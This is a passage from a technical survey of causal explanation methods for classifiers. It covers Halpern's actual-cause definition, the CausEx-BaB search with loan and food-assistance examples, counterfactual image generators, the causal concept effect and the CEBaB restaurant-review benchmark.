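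Formally, take an SCM with its background terms as they were in the actual case, and let φ be the outcome to explain. A set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both hold in the actual case.
- **AC2.** There are different values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ fails under do(X = x′, W = w).
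- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the main condition. Variables outside X and W follow their equations, and when W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

The definition also handles max(x₁, x₂), where masking one input at a time attributed nothing to either input. If both inputs are 1, the pair is a cause of the output, though neither input is a cause by itself. For min(x₁, x₂) with the same inputs, each input is a cause by itself.

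### A loan application

In Strobel and colleagues' main example, a bank's network uses five yes-or-no features to predict how likely an applicant is to default. The bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so a background term of 1 reverses the result of the rest of the equation.

| Feature | Equation | Background term | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, high income | U₁ | 1 | 1 |
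| X₂, negative cashflow | (X₃ and not X₁) ⊕ U₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₃, high expenses | X₁ ⊕ U₃ | 0 | 1 |
| X₄, unsecured exposure | (X₂ and not X₅) ⊕ U₄ | 1 | 0 |
| X₅, has a guarantor | U₅ | 0 | 0 |

This applicant is an exception to two of the rules. Cashflow is negative despite the high income, and there is no unsecured exposure even though cashflow is negative and nobody guarantees the loan. The network's score is 0.66, so the bank classifies the applicant as high risk.

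Setting high expenses, X₃, to 0 leaves cashflow negative, because the bracketed term in its equation is 0 whenever income is high, whatever the expenses are. Nothing else changes either, so the network receives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and outputs 0.41. High expenses are therefore an actual cause of the high-risk label, with no contingency.

Setting negative cashflow, X₂, to 0 also changes unsecured exposure, X₄, from 0 to 1, because the bracket in the equation for X₄ becomes 0 and the background term reverses that to 1. The network then receives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and the score stays at or above 0.5. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value of 0, the network receives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the score falls below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore also an actual cause, but only with X₄ as a contingency. There are no other minimal causes.

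The ⊕ produces the strange result that better cashflow creates unsecured exposure, because it turns an applicant who is an exception to a rule into one for whom the rule is reversed. If the equation instead allowed for some unrecorded circumstance that prevents unsecured exposure, X₄ would stay at 0 when cashflow improved, and negative cashflow would pass the ordinary but-for test. The ⊕ is convenient, though, because it lets us work out every background term from the applicant's record, whereas we often couldn't tell whether a preventing circumstance was present.

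If the model is right, the applicant could get out of the high-risk class by cutting expenses but not by fixing their cashflow. An actual cause that depends on a contingency may therefore explain the decision without being a good basis for advice.

Halpern acknowledges that holding facts fixed can give odd results. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without it. To avoid this, Halpern excludes contingencies that lead to situations much less normal than the actual one, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm does not exclude such contingencies.

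### Searching many contingencies at once

A brute-force search would try every set of features as a cause and, for each one, every possible contingency. Each variable can belong to the cause, belong to the contingency, or follow its equation, so n variables have up to 3ⁿ combinations. That is 243 for the loan example and about 23 trillion for 28 variables.

Strobel and colleagues' algorithm, CausEx-BaB, groups these combinations and tries to settle a whole group in one calculation:

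1. Take candidate sets in order of size, starting with single variables. Skip any set that contains a cause already found, since it can't be minimal.
2. Flip every variable in the candidate set. Leave the others undecided between following their equations and staying at their actual values.
3. Work out an interval for each variable that covers every value it could take, and use these intervals to calculate an interval for the network's output.
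4. If the whole output interval is at or above the threshold, discard the group, because no contingency in it works. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the candidate satisfies AC2. Otherwise, pick an undecided variable, split the group according to that variable's two possible roles, and repeat from step 3.

To test a candidate set, it is enough to flip every variable in it. If some change altered the decision while leaving one of those variables at its actual value, that variable could move to the contingency, and the set would not be minimal.

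To push intervals through the yes-or-no equations, the algorithm replaces the logic with arithmetic that agrees with it on 0 and 1:

not a = 1 - a, a and b = ab, a or b = a + b - ab, a ⊕ b = a + b - 2ab

The next step is to bound the network's output. Consider a neuron that computes max(0, 2a - b + 0.5), where a lies between 0 and 1 and b is 1. The sum inside lies between -0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval that is certain to contain the network's output. The interval may be too wide, which causes extra splitting but never a wrong answer. For example, if two neurons both output a, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives -1 to 1.

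In the loan example, the candidate {X₁} starts with an output interval of 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to decide whether it is a cause. After splits on X₂ and X₃, the outputs in all four groups are at or above 0.5, so high income is not a cause. For {X₂}, only the value of X₄ is uncertain, and one split finds the contingency. For {X₃}, no values are uncertain, so the interval is the single number 0.41. Of the 26 larger sets, 22 contain X₂ or X₃ and can be skipped. The algorithm checks the other four and rejects them.

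Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and returns exactly the actual causes, each with a contingency of the smallest possible size. If the user limits the size of the sets to save time, the guarantee covers only causes up to that size.

The proof doesn't promise speed. In the worst case no group can be settled until every variable has a role, and the algorithm examines almost 2 × 3ⁿ groups, which is still O(3ⁿ). Calculating intervals also takes longer than running the network once, so the algorithm could then be slower than brute force. A method that is always fast is unlikely to exist, since Halpern proved that even checking whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. (Strobel and colleagues' appendix puts the 2015 definition in a harder complexity class, D₂ᴾ, but that result belongs to the 2005 version. Halpern's paper gives D₁ᴾ.)

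### How far the search scales

Strobel and colleagues generated random causal graphs with a few highly connected variables and trained a network on data from each graph. The main tests used networks with 480 hidden neurons. They sought to explain why the output lay within 0.3 of its actual value, so a cause was a minimal set of features that could move it further than that. They ran nine cases for each number of variables, with a limit of 180 seconds per case.

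| Variables | CausEx-BaB, median seconds | Brute force, median seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 |
| 22 | 6.7 | no run finished |
| 28 | 34.5 | no run finished |

CausEx-BaB finished every run with up to 28 variables, but a third of its runs timed out at 30 variables and all of them did at 34. Brute force finished every run with up to 20 variables. Whenever both methods finished, they found exactly the same causes, which is a check on the code as well as the proof. ACI, a heuristic search that offers no guarantee, was fastest with up to ten variables but timed out on most runs with 14 or more. An integer programming approach failed on every run with ten or more variables.

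Running time depended much less on the size of the network than on the number of variables. With ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons raised the median time only from 3.9 to 4.4 seconds. But even 8,160 neurons is very small by current standards, and the bounds from interval arithmetic tend to get looser as a network gets deeper, so these tests can't show how well the method would work on a large network.

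A complete list of causes can also be too long to use. CausEx-BaB found 10,885 minimal causes in the 115 runs it completed. About 41 per cent of these causes contained more than eight variables, and only 0.5 per cent were single variables. However, 18 per cent of the runs had no cause. By the definition, no combination of inputs in those runs could move the output by more than 0.3. If one could, the features it changed would satisfy AC2, with all the others as the contingency.

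### What assuming independence costs

The same reasoning shows what happens when someone ignores the causal graph and treats the inputs as independent. Suppose that changing the features in a set C flips the decision while every other input stays as it was. Now bring back the graph, and let the contingency W be all the variables outside C. The intervention

do(C = new values, W = actual values)

sets every variable by hand, so the equations play no part, and the network receives exactly the same input as before. The decision flips, and C satisfies AC2. This is true for any graph. A set found by assuming independence can therefore fail to be an actual cause in only one way, which is by breaking AC3: some smaller part of it would have been enough once other variables were allowed to respond.

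Strobel and colleagues' second loan applicant is an example of this. The applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure, a guarantor and cashflow that isn't negative, and the bank again classifies them as high risk. If the features are independent, there are three minimal causes: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. With the equations, income is a cause by itself, because a high income would also lower this applicant's expenses. The two pairs that include income are therefore no longer minimal. Expenses with exposure is still a cause, with cashflow held fixed.

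This difference again depends on the ⊕ in the equation for expenses. Because the applicant had high expenses despite a low income, the equation implies that a high income would give them low expenses. If the equation instead let either a high income or some other circumstance produce high expenses, a high income would leave their expenses high, and income would not be a cause by itself. For the first applicant, assuming independence does not change the list of causes.

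Strobel and colleagues reran the search on 111 cases from the artificial data after removing all the arrows between variables. It found 59 per cent more causes, which were 20 per cent larger on average, but recovered only 33 per cent of the true minimal ones. Of the 15,776 sets it found, 20.7 per cent matched a true cause and 74.3 per cent were valid but not minimal, as expected from the argument above. Strobel and colleagues call the remaining 5.0 per cent "spurious", which is puzzling because, by the same argument, no set the search finds should fail AC2.

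### Food assistance and the meaning of "spurious"

The same word appears in Strobel and colleagues' case study of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a small sample of cases each year to find out how often households get the wrong benefits. The researchers trained a network on records from 2024 to predict which cases contain an error, so that reviewers could look at those first. The network has 20 yes-or-no inputs. Ten are raw facts, such as whether the household has a disabled member, and the other ten follow from these by the programme's rules, such as whether the household passes the asset test.

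The test households that the network flagged for review had only 11 distinct profiles, and the researchers explained all of them. CausEx-BaB took a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for brute force. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the rules in place and 50 when the researchers treated the 20 inputs as independent. Of the 1,118 causes found under the independence assumption, 14.8 per cent matched a cause found with the rules, and 14.9 per cent were "spurious".

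According to an appendix, Strobel and colleagues counted a cause as spurious if the household was still flagged after they changed the cause's features, let the rules recompute the derived inputs that depend on them, and ran the network again. This is the but-for test with no contingency, which is stricter than AC2. Negative cashflow in the loan example would be spurious by this test, since changing it leaves the applicant at high risk unless we hold unsecured exposure fixed. Yet the paper presents it as one of the two actual causes of that applicant's high-risk prediction.

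The 14.9 per cent is therefore the share of sets whose features would make no difference if someone changed them and the rules then updated everything else, not the share that fail to be causes under Halpern's definition. This figure is useful, especially to anyone who wants to act on an explanation. But the comparison is uneven, because causes found with the rules can also fail this test when they need a contingency. CausEx-BaB already finds the smallest contingency for each cause, so it would be easy to count how many of the 23 need one.

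Contingencies raise a further problem because the derived inputs are determined by other inputs by definition. One derived input is whether the household has an elderly or disabled member. For a household with a disabled member and no elderly one, AC2 allows us to change "has a disabled member" to no while holding "has an elderly or disabled member" at yes. No real household could have such a record, so the network's output for it means little. Modelling the rules was supposed to prevent such inputs, but contingencies allow them again. A cause may also include a derived input such as "eligible", which Strobel and colleagues acknowledge a caseworker could not change without changing the facts that determine it.

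In other ways the case study favours the method. The causal graph comes from written regulations, so the researchers didn't have to guess it or learn it from data, although they simplified the rules by leaving out deductions and state waivers. For a real loan applicant, somebody would have to defend every equation, and the two applicants above show how much can depend on the form of one equation. The network was weak: it was 62.8 per cent accurate, and always predicting the more common answer would have been 60.3 per cent accurate. This doesn't make the explanations wrong, since they concern what the network does, but 11 profiles from one network are too few to show how much assuming independent inputs usually harms an explanation.

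The method also requires every variable to be binary. Income, for example, has to be coded as "high" or "not high", so an applicant can't learn from the explanation how much more they would need to earn. With continuous variables, the search would no longer run over a finite list, and Strobel and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

### Actual causes in images

Researchers had already applied Halpern's definitions to image classifiers, treating the inputs as independent. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when a masking colour covers the rest.

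A minimal sufficient set of pixels is just enough to keep the label, whereas an actual cause is a set of features whose change would remove the outcome. For max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs at 1 and a masking value of 0, each input is a minimal sufficient set by itself, while the actual cause is the pair. For min(x₁, x₂), each input is an actual cause by itself, and the minimal sufficient set is the pair. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) proves that if the inputs are independent and some change to them would alter the output, every minimal sufficient set contains at least one member of an actual cause. Under these conditions, there is no need to search for contingencies separately.

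Finding several explanations for one image can expose mistakes that a single explanation would miss. One classifier labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Two of the explanations included part of the racket, but a patch of the player's shorts was also enough to produce the label. The classifier's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of the others (about 0.23).

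An exact search is infeasible for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. The related tool ReX, from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), divides the image into four random rectangles and tests which combinations keep the label. It subdivides the rectangles that matter, repeats the process from other random divisions, and averages the results into a ranking of pixels. It then uncovers pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. Its explanations covered 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average. They are always sufficient for the label but, unlike the causes from CausEx-BaB, may not be minimal.

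Chockler, Kelly and Kroening defend treating pixels as independent on the grounds that covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye, the same argument that supported the average causal effect for images. They accept that this argument doesn't apply to tabular data. Chockler and Halpern think that even in images, some pixels may be causally connected. In their example, switching one pixel on turns another off. A method that ignores this connection could not take into account how switching the first pixel off would affect the second.

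## Changing the factors behind an image

People who want a face classifier explained are more likely to ask about a visible feature, such as a beard, than about single pixels. They might ask whether a network that labels faces as female or male would have classified this face differently with a beard. A beard is a factor behind the image, a property of the person that affects thousands of pixels at once. Which pixels it affects depends on the face, the lighting and the angle of the head. Answering this question requires labels for the factors in each image, a causal graph that connects them, and a way to generate an image from the changed factors.

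### A small network for each factor

Parafita and Vitrià built a method out of these parts. Its core is what they call a distributional causal graph, a causal Bayesian network that uses small neural networks in place of probability tables. The user supplies the arrows. Each factor gets its own network, which takes the values of the factor's direct causes and outputs a probability distribution. For a yes-or-no factor such as a beard, this is a single probability. For a factor such as size, it can be a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training makes the factor labels in the dataset as probable as possible. To draw a value for a normally distributed factor, one takes a random background term eᵢ from a standard normal distribution and computes

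xᵢ = μ(paᵢ) + σ(paᵢ) × eᵢ

With the background terms included, the graph is an SCM, so it can in principle supply counterfactuals. The three steps in the slippery-floor example are called abduction, action and prediction. In another of Parafita and Vitrià's examples, an image shows a coloured object, and changing its shape also changes its scale. Suppose cubes have an average scale of 0.9 and spheres 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the image shows a cube with a scale of 1.0.

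1. Abduction infers the background term from the actual case: (1.0 - 0.9) / 0.05 = 2.
2. Action sets the shape to "sphere".
3. Prediction recomputes the scale with the same background term: 1.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.2.

The sphere is large for its shape because the cube was too. Changing the shape and leaving the scale at 1.0 would have produced an unusually small sphere.

Parafita and Vitrià skip abduction. They keep every factor that the intervention cannot affect and draw new values for the factors downstream of it, so the sphere's scale would vary around 1.1. They do this because the result of abduction can depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose a factor has three categories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One can draw a category by giving each one a stretch of the range from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and picking a random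 number in that range. If the stretches come in the order 1, 2, 3, an image in category 1 has a number below 0.5. Abduction keeps that number, so after the intervention the image stays in category 1 with probability 0.4 and moves to category 2 with probability 0.6. If the order is 1, 3, 2, it can move to category 3 but never to category 2. Both orders fit the data equally well. Drawing new values avoids the choice but discards whatever was unusual about the object.

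An image generator then edits the original picture to match each new set of factors, and the classifier scores the results. Comparing the average score with the original picture's score gives the effect of the intervention.

### A test without a generator

Parafita and Vitrià tested the method on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn images of an object in a room. It contains every combination of six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, the object's shape and scale, and the camera's orientation. They could therefore look up each counterfactual image instead of generating it.

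They added a "type", decided by a weighted coin toss, which the classifier had to predict. Type is not visible in the image, but it influences other factors, including the floor's hue. They also made each image's brightness depend on the floor and wall hues, and discarded images that were too dark or too bright. Brightness is a collider, so this selection made the two hues associated with each other. The wall's hue therefore became associated with type, although neither affects the other.

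Parafita and Vitrià took one image that the classifier had mislabelled and tried every value of every factor, with 100 samples for each. The floor's hue was the only factor that could correct the label when changed alone. The image's floor hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and a value between 0.6 and 0.9 would have given the right label. They conclude that the floor's hue caused the error.

Because every image came from the collection, no generator could have distorted the result. But this is one explanation of one image, and the researchers had no independent record of which factors the classifier used. "Error" may also be too strong a word, because type only makes some hues more likely than others, and even the best possible classifier would mislabel some images.

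They could not run the same test on faces because no generator they examined was good enough. CausalGAN creates a face from random numbers and a list of factors, so the result may look nothing like the original person. Fader Networks and AttGAN start from the original photograph, but their images got worse as more factors changed, and one intervention can change many factors. Both also train with a critic, a second network that penalises unrealistic results. In a collection of celebrity photographs, a woman with a moustache counts as unrealistic, so the generator may leave out the moustache or make the face less feminine to match it.

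Parafita and Vitrià wanted a generator that can produce any combination of factors an intervention might lead to, even one that is rare in the data. It should also be able to change the factors in the graph while preserving everything else about the picture, and its images should look real.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ask about a whole set of images instead of one. They call the factors concepts. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

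CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] - E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

They compare it with the same difference without the interventions, which they call ConExp:

ConExp = E[f(I) | C = 1] - E[f(I) | C = 0]

ConExp compares images that contain the concept with different images that don't, while CaCE compares versions of the same images with and without it. CaCE also keeps all other concepts unchanged, whereas Parafita and Vitrià let downstream factors change in response. CaCE therefore measures the concept's direct effect on the classifier's output, excluding any effect through other factors the concept would change.

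Goyal and colleagues' opening example is a classifier that detects bicycles in a dataset where cars and bicycles often appear together. Suppose there are 100 street photographs, 50 of them with a bicycle. Cars appear in 45 of the photographs with a bicycle and in 5 of the others. The classifier outputs 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't, and it ignores cars. Its average output is then

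- with a car: (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.82
- without a car: (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.18

ConExp gives cars a score of 0.64, compared with 0.8 for bicycles themselves. Editing the cars out of every photograph would not change any output, so the CaCE of cars is 0.

Goyal and colleagues produced such a case by training a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images of a single coloured bar. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red. The researchers recoloured the bars in the test images and found that the classifier had learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was 0. TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

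TCAV finds a direction in the network's hidden layers that separates images with the concept from other images. Its score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for that class. When nearly all horizontal bars are red, the direction for "red" may partly be a direction for "horizontal". A TCAV score of 1.0 and a CaCE of 0.6 are also not on the same scale, because the TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect.

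### Estimating the effect with an autoencoder

Nobody can recolour a real photograph as easily as a drawn bar. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from z, the class label and the concept label. They used it in two ways:

- **Dec-CaCE** draws a random z, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and subtracts the classifier's two outputs. Averaging over many draws gives the estimate.
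- **EncDec-CaCE** encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's output for the new image with its output for the original. This also gives an effect for a single image.

They tested both on datasets with varying amounts of confounding. In the bathroom data, they pasted the same kind of object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the classifier didn't use the object. In the face data, the classes were women and men, and the concept was blonde hair. The second column below gives the share of images with the concept in each class, listing horizontal bars before vertical bars, bathrooms before showers, and women before men.

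| Concept | Share in each class (%) | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
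| Pasted object | 99 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Blonde hair | 60 / 40 | 0.05* | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99 / 1 | 0.52* | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 99 / 50 | 0.18* | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

*Estimated with another image generator, StarGAN.

ConExp was too high every time. In the first row, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a ConExp of 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, almost exactly the 0.21 in the table. Dec-CaCE stayed within about 0.05 of the true effect for bars and pasted objects, but EncDec-CaCE was often half the true effect or less. One possible reason is that EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a generated one, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors affect the difference. Another is that z may still carry information about the original colour.

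EncDec-CaCE looks better on faces, but the reference value there is also an EncDec-CaCE, computed with StarGAN. Two generators could make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a known effect.

The remaining dataset contained coloured handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each digit. Goyal and colleagues measured the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. This average cannot exceed 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. As the link between digit and colour weakened, the true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058. Both autoencoder estimates stayed within 0.005 of the true effect, while ConExp fell from 0.154 to 0.118.

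### When the generator changes more than the concept

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the generated images. Suppose a gender classifier uses the jaw but not beards, and gives a probability of "woman" of 0.9 for a narrow jaw and 0.1 for a wide one. The generator was trained on images in which almost all the people with beards are men. When it is used to add beards to women with narrow jaws, it also widens the jaw in 40 per cent of the pictures. The average output then changes by 0.4 × (0.1 - 0.9) = -0.32, although the true effect of a beard is 0, because the generator has reproduced the association between beards and wide jaws.

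Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder may learn such confounding, for instance by drawing cars when asked for bicycles. They think the autoencoder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their best evidence comes from the tests on bars, digits and pasted objects, where the true effects are known. Using a better autoencoder also helped. On the digits, a convolutional one came 8 to 49 per cent closer to the true effect than a simpler one.

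For datasets without a known effect, Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. On the digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless label at random to half the images, which should have no effect, and the estimated effect was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues say that passing these checks does not show that an estimate is right. The second check is an especially weak answer to the objection, because a random label is not associated with anything, so the autoencoder has no confounding to learn.

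A harder test would use a concept that correlates with the class but has no effect, like colour in the 90/10 bars. The published estimates leave out that dataset. All the planted confounding was also between the concept and the class, and the autoencoder receives the class label as an input, which helps it account for that confounding. It has no such input for an unlabelled factor, such as make-up that often accompanies blonde hair.

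Two studies of face software had people check the images. The larger, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), reports 555,000 human judgements on the attributes and identities of 10,200 synthetic faces. Such judgements can show when an edit to a face's skin tone has also changed its apparent age, but they only cover attributes that the annotators were asked about.

The earlier study, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), compares synthetic faces that are matched except for chosen attributes. The gender classifiers appeared to be biased by gender and skin colour when tested on ordinary photographs, but with matched faces the biases came from gender, hair length, age and facial hair. For text, people can write the edits, as in *CEBaB* (2022), which needs no generator.

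### Image generators since 2020

Newer generators partly overcome the obstacle that stopped Parafita and Vitrià. These generators start from the original picture, follow a causal graph and often produce convincing images, but they still don't reliably make the requested change without altering anything else.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) added the missing abduction step for images. An encoder infers the image's background term, which covers everything in the image that the graph leaves out, and a decoder redraws the image with the new factors. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* that this approach assumes that the graph is known, that no two variables share a hidden cause, and that one can work backwards from each value to its background term.

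Researchers can't compare a counterfactual image, such as a man with a beard he never grew, with a real photograph, so they test for properties that any correct counterfactual must have. Changing nothing should return the original image (composition). A requested change should appear in the result (effectiveness), and factors that the change cannot affect should stay the same (minimality). Researchers usually measure the last two with other classifiers, which can learn misleading associations of their own. In Melistas and colleagues' comparison, hierarchical VAEs, which encode an image at several levels of detail, did best on most datasets and measures.

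Melistas and colleagues also show edits made without following the causal graph, such as a picture of a man changed into a woman with the beard left in place. They consider this a failure because gender affects beards in their graph. But the edited image is the right one for testing how a classifier responds to the other signs of gender while the beard stays the same, which is the kind of effect CaCE measures.

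Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, tested six methods on celebrity photographs. They scored each requested change by F1, which is 1 when a separate classifier finds the new attribute in exactly the images that should have it. The best scores were 0.997 for gender and 0.866 for age, but only 0.522 for beards and 0.497 for baldness. The method that did best on beards also altered much of the rest of the face. Its images differed from the originals by 0.351 on a measure of visible difference. In a related test, faces generated without reference to the original differed by about 0.51. Another method kept the difference to 0.055, but its F1 for beards was 0.215.

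They found the same trade-off in brain scans when they tried to enlarge the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. One method runs the generator backwards to recover the noise that would have produced the scan, then runs it forwards with the new ventricle volume. It produced 82.1 per cent of the requested enlargement. A method that edits the scan directly produced 46.8 per cent, but returned much closer to the original when the researchers reversed the change. If a classifier's output rises in proportion to ventricle size, and the full enlargement would raise it by 0.10, the direct method would show a rise of only about 0.05. Anyone using these images to explain a classifier should therefore measure how much of the requested change the method produced.

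Running a generator backwards does not guarantee that the recovered noise is the true background term. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions for such a guarantee. As Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out, these conditions apply to how the generator is trained, so a ready-made generator does not meet them.

Chest X-rays give an example of a generator changing too much. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used several generators to add or remove pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. A hierarchical VAE succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time, but afterwards a classifier recognised the patient's original sex in only 77.1 per cent of the images. Their own generator, RadCF, succeeded only 65.9 per cent of the time, but the classifier recognised the original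 sex in 96.8 per cent of its images.

The causal graph can be wrong too. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, generated coloured digits from known equations and compared three ways of setting the other factors when one is changed: holding them fixed, letting them follow their associations, and letting them follow the graph. These resemble the three ways of filling in missing features for Shapley values. Holding factors fixed failed when the changed factor had effects, and following associations failed when it had causes. Following the graph worked in both cases, but when the researchers reversed its arrows, it did as badly as the worse of the other two methods. On real chest X-rays, they changed lung size and correctly asked for everything else to stay the same, but the effusion label still flipped about 30 per cent of the time.

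Imperfect generators can still expose a classifier's mistakes. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, using progressively stronger planted associations between effusion and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then used RadCF to try to change only the direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11 per cent with no planted association to 47 per cent with the strongest, while the classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The rise is better evidence than any single figure, because some of the 11 per cent may come from RadCF altering the effusion.

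## Restaurant reviews: testing explanations against measured effects

*CEBaB* avoided the problems of image generators by having people edit text. It collected thousands of edits to restaurant reviews, measured how each edit changed a network's output, and checked how well several explanation methods predicted the change.

### The reviews and their edits

The researchers started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite the reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. For example, one worker turned "The food was average, but the service was terrible" into a review of above-average food and the same terrible service.

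The edits brought the dataset to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave the text an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of the labels matched what the editor intended. At least three of the five raters agreed on the star rating for 88 per cent of the texts.

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one aspect. The dataset contains nearly 9,800 such pairs. A network trained on both texts in a pair could learn the effect of the edit directly, so the researchers used 1,755 training texts, each from a different original.

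### Measuring an effect and scoring a prediction

For a network f, a review x and its edited version x′, the individual causal concept effect is

effect = f(x′) - f(x)

The network gives a probability for each number of stars, so the effect of an edit is a list of five changes in probability. Averaging the effects of all edits of the same kind, such as those that turn a negative opinion of the food into a positive one, estimates the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues defined for images.

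Suppose a network gives these (invented) probabilities for the review with the terrible service, and an explanation method predicts the effect of improving the food:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Edited | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Measured effect, e | -0.20 | -0.15 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
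| Predicted effect, p | -0.10 | -0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The researchers score the prediction in three ways:

- **Euclidean distance**, √Σ(eᵢ - pᵢ)², is 0.20 here.
- **Cosine distance**, 1 - e·p / (|e| |p|), compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.17.
- **Norm difference**, the gap between |e| and |p|, compares only their sizes. Here it is 0.36 - 0.29 = 0.07.

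A method's error is the average of one of these distances over the edit pairs.

The star ratings also let us compare the network with human readers. The table below shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The network is BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained further to predict the ratings.

| Aspect | Change in readers' ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
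|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The researchers consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the order is the same. But BERT seems to give service and ambiance more weight than readers do. A correct explanation of BERT should report 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 better describes how readers respond.

### The methods and their scores

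The researchers included a very simple baseline called the approximate counterfactual. To predict how better food would change a rating, it uses a classifier to label the aspects of the original review, then picks a different real review with a positive label for food and the same labels for the other three aspects. The prediction is the network's output for this second review minus its output for the original.

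The other methods were more elaborate. ConExp, which Goyal and colleagues had tested on images, compares average outputs and predicts the same effect for every review. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and records the difference in the prediction. The version of TCAV used here measures how strongly the output responds to a step in a concept's direction, not just how often it rises. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide credit among such directions.

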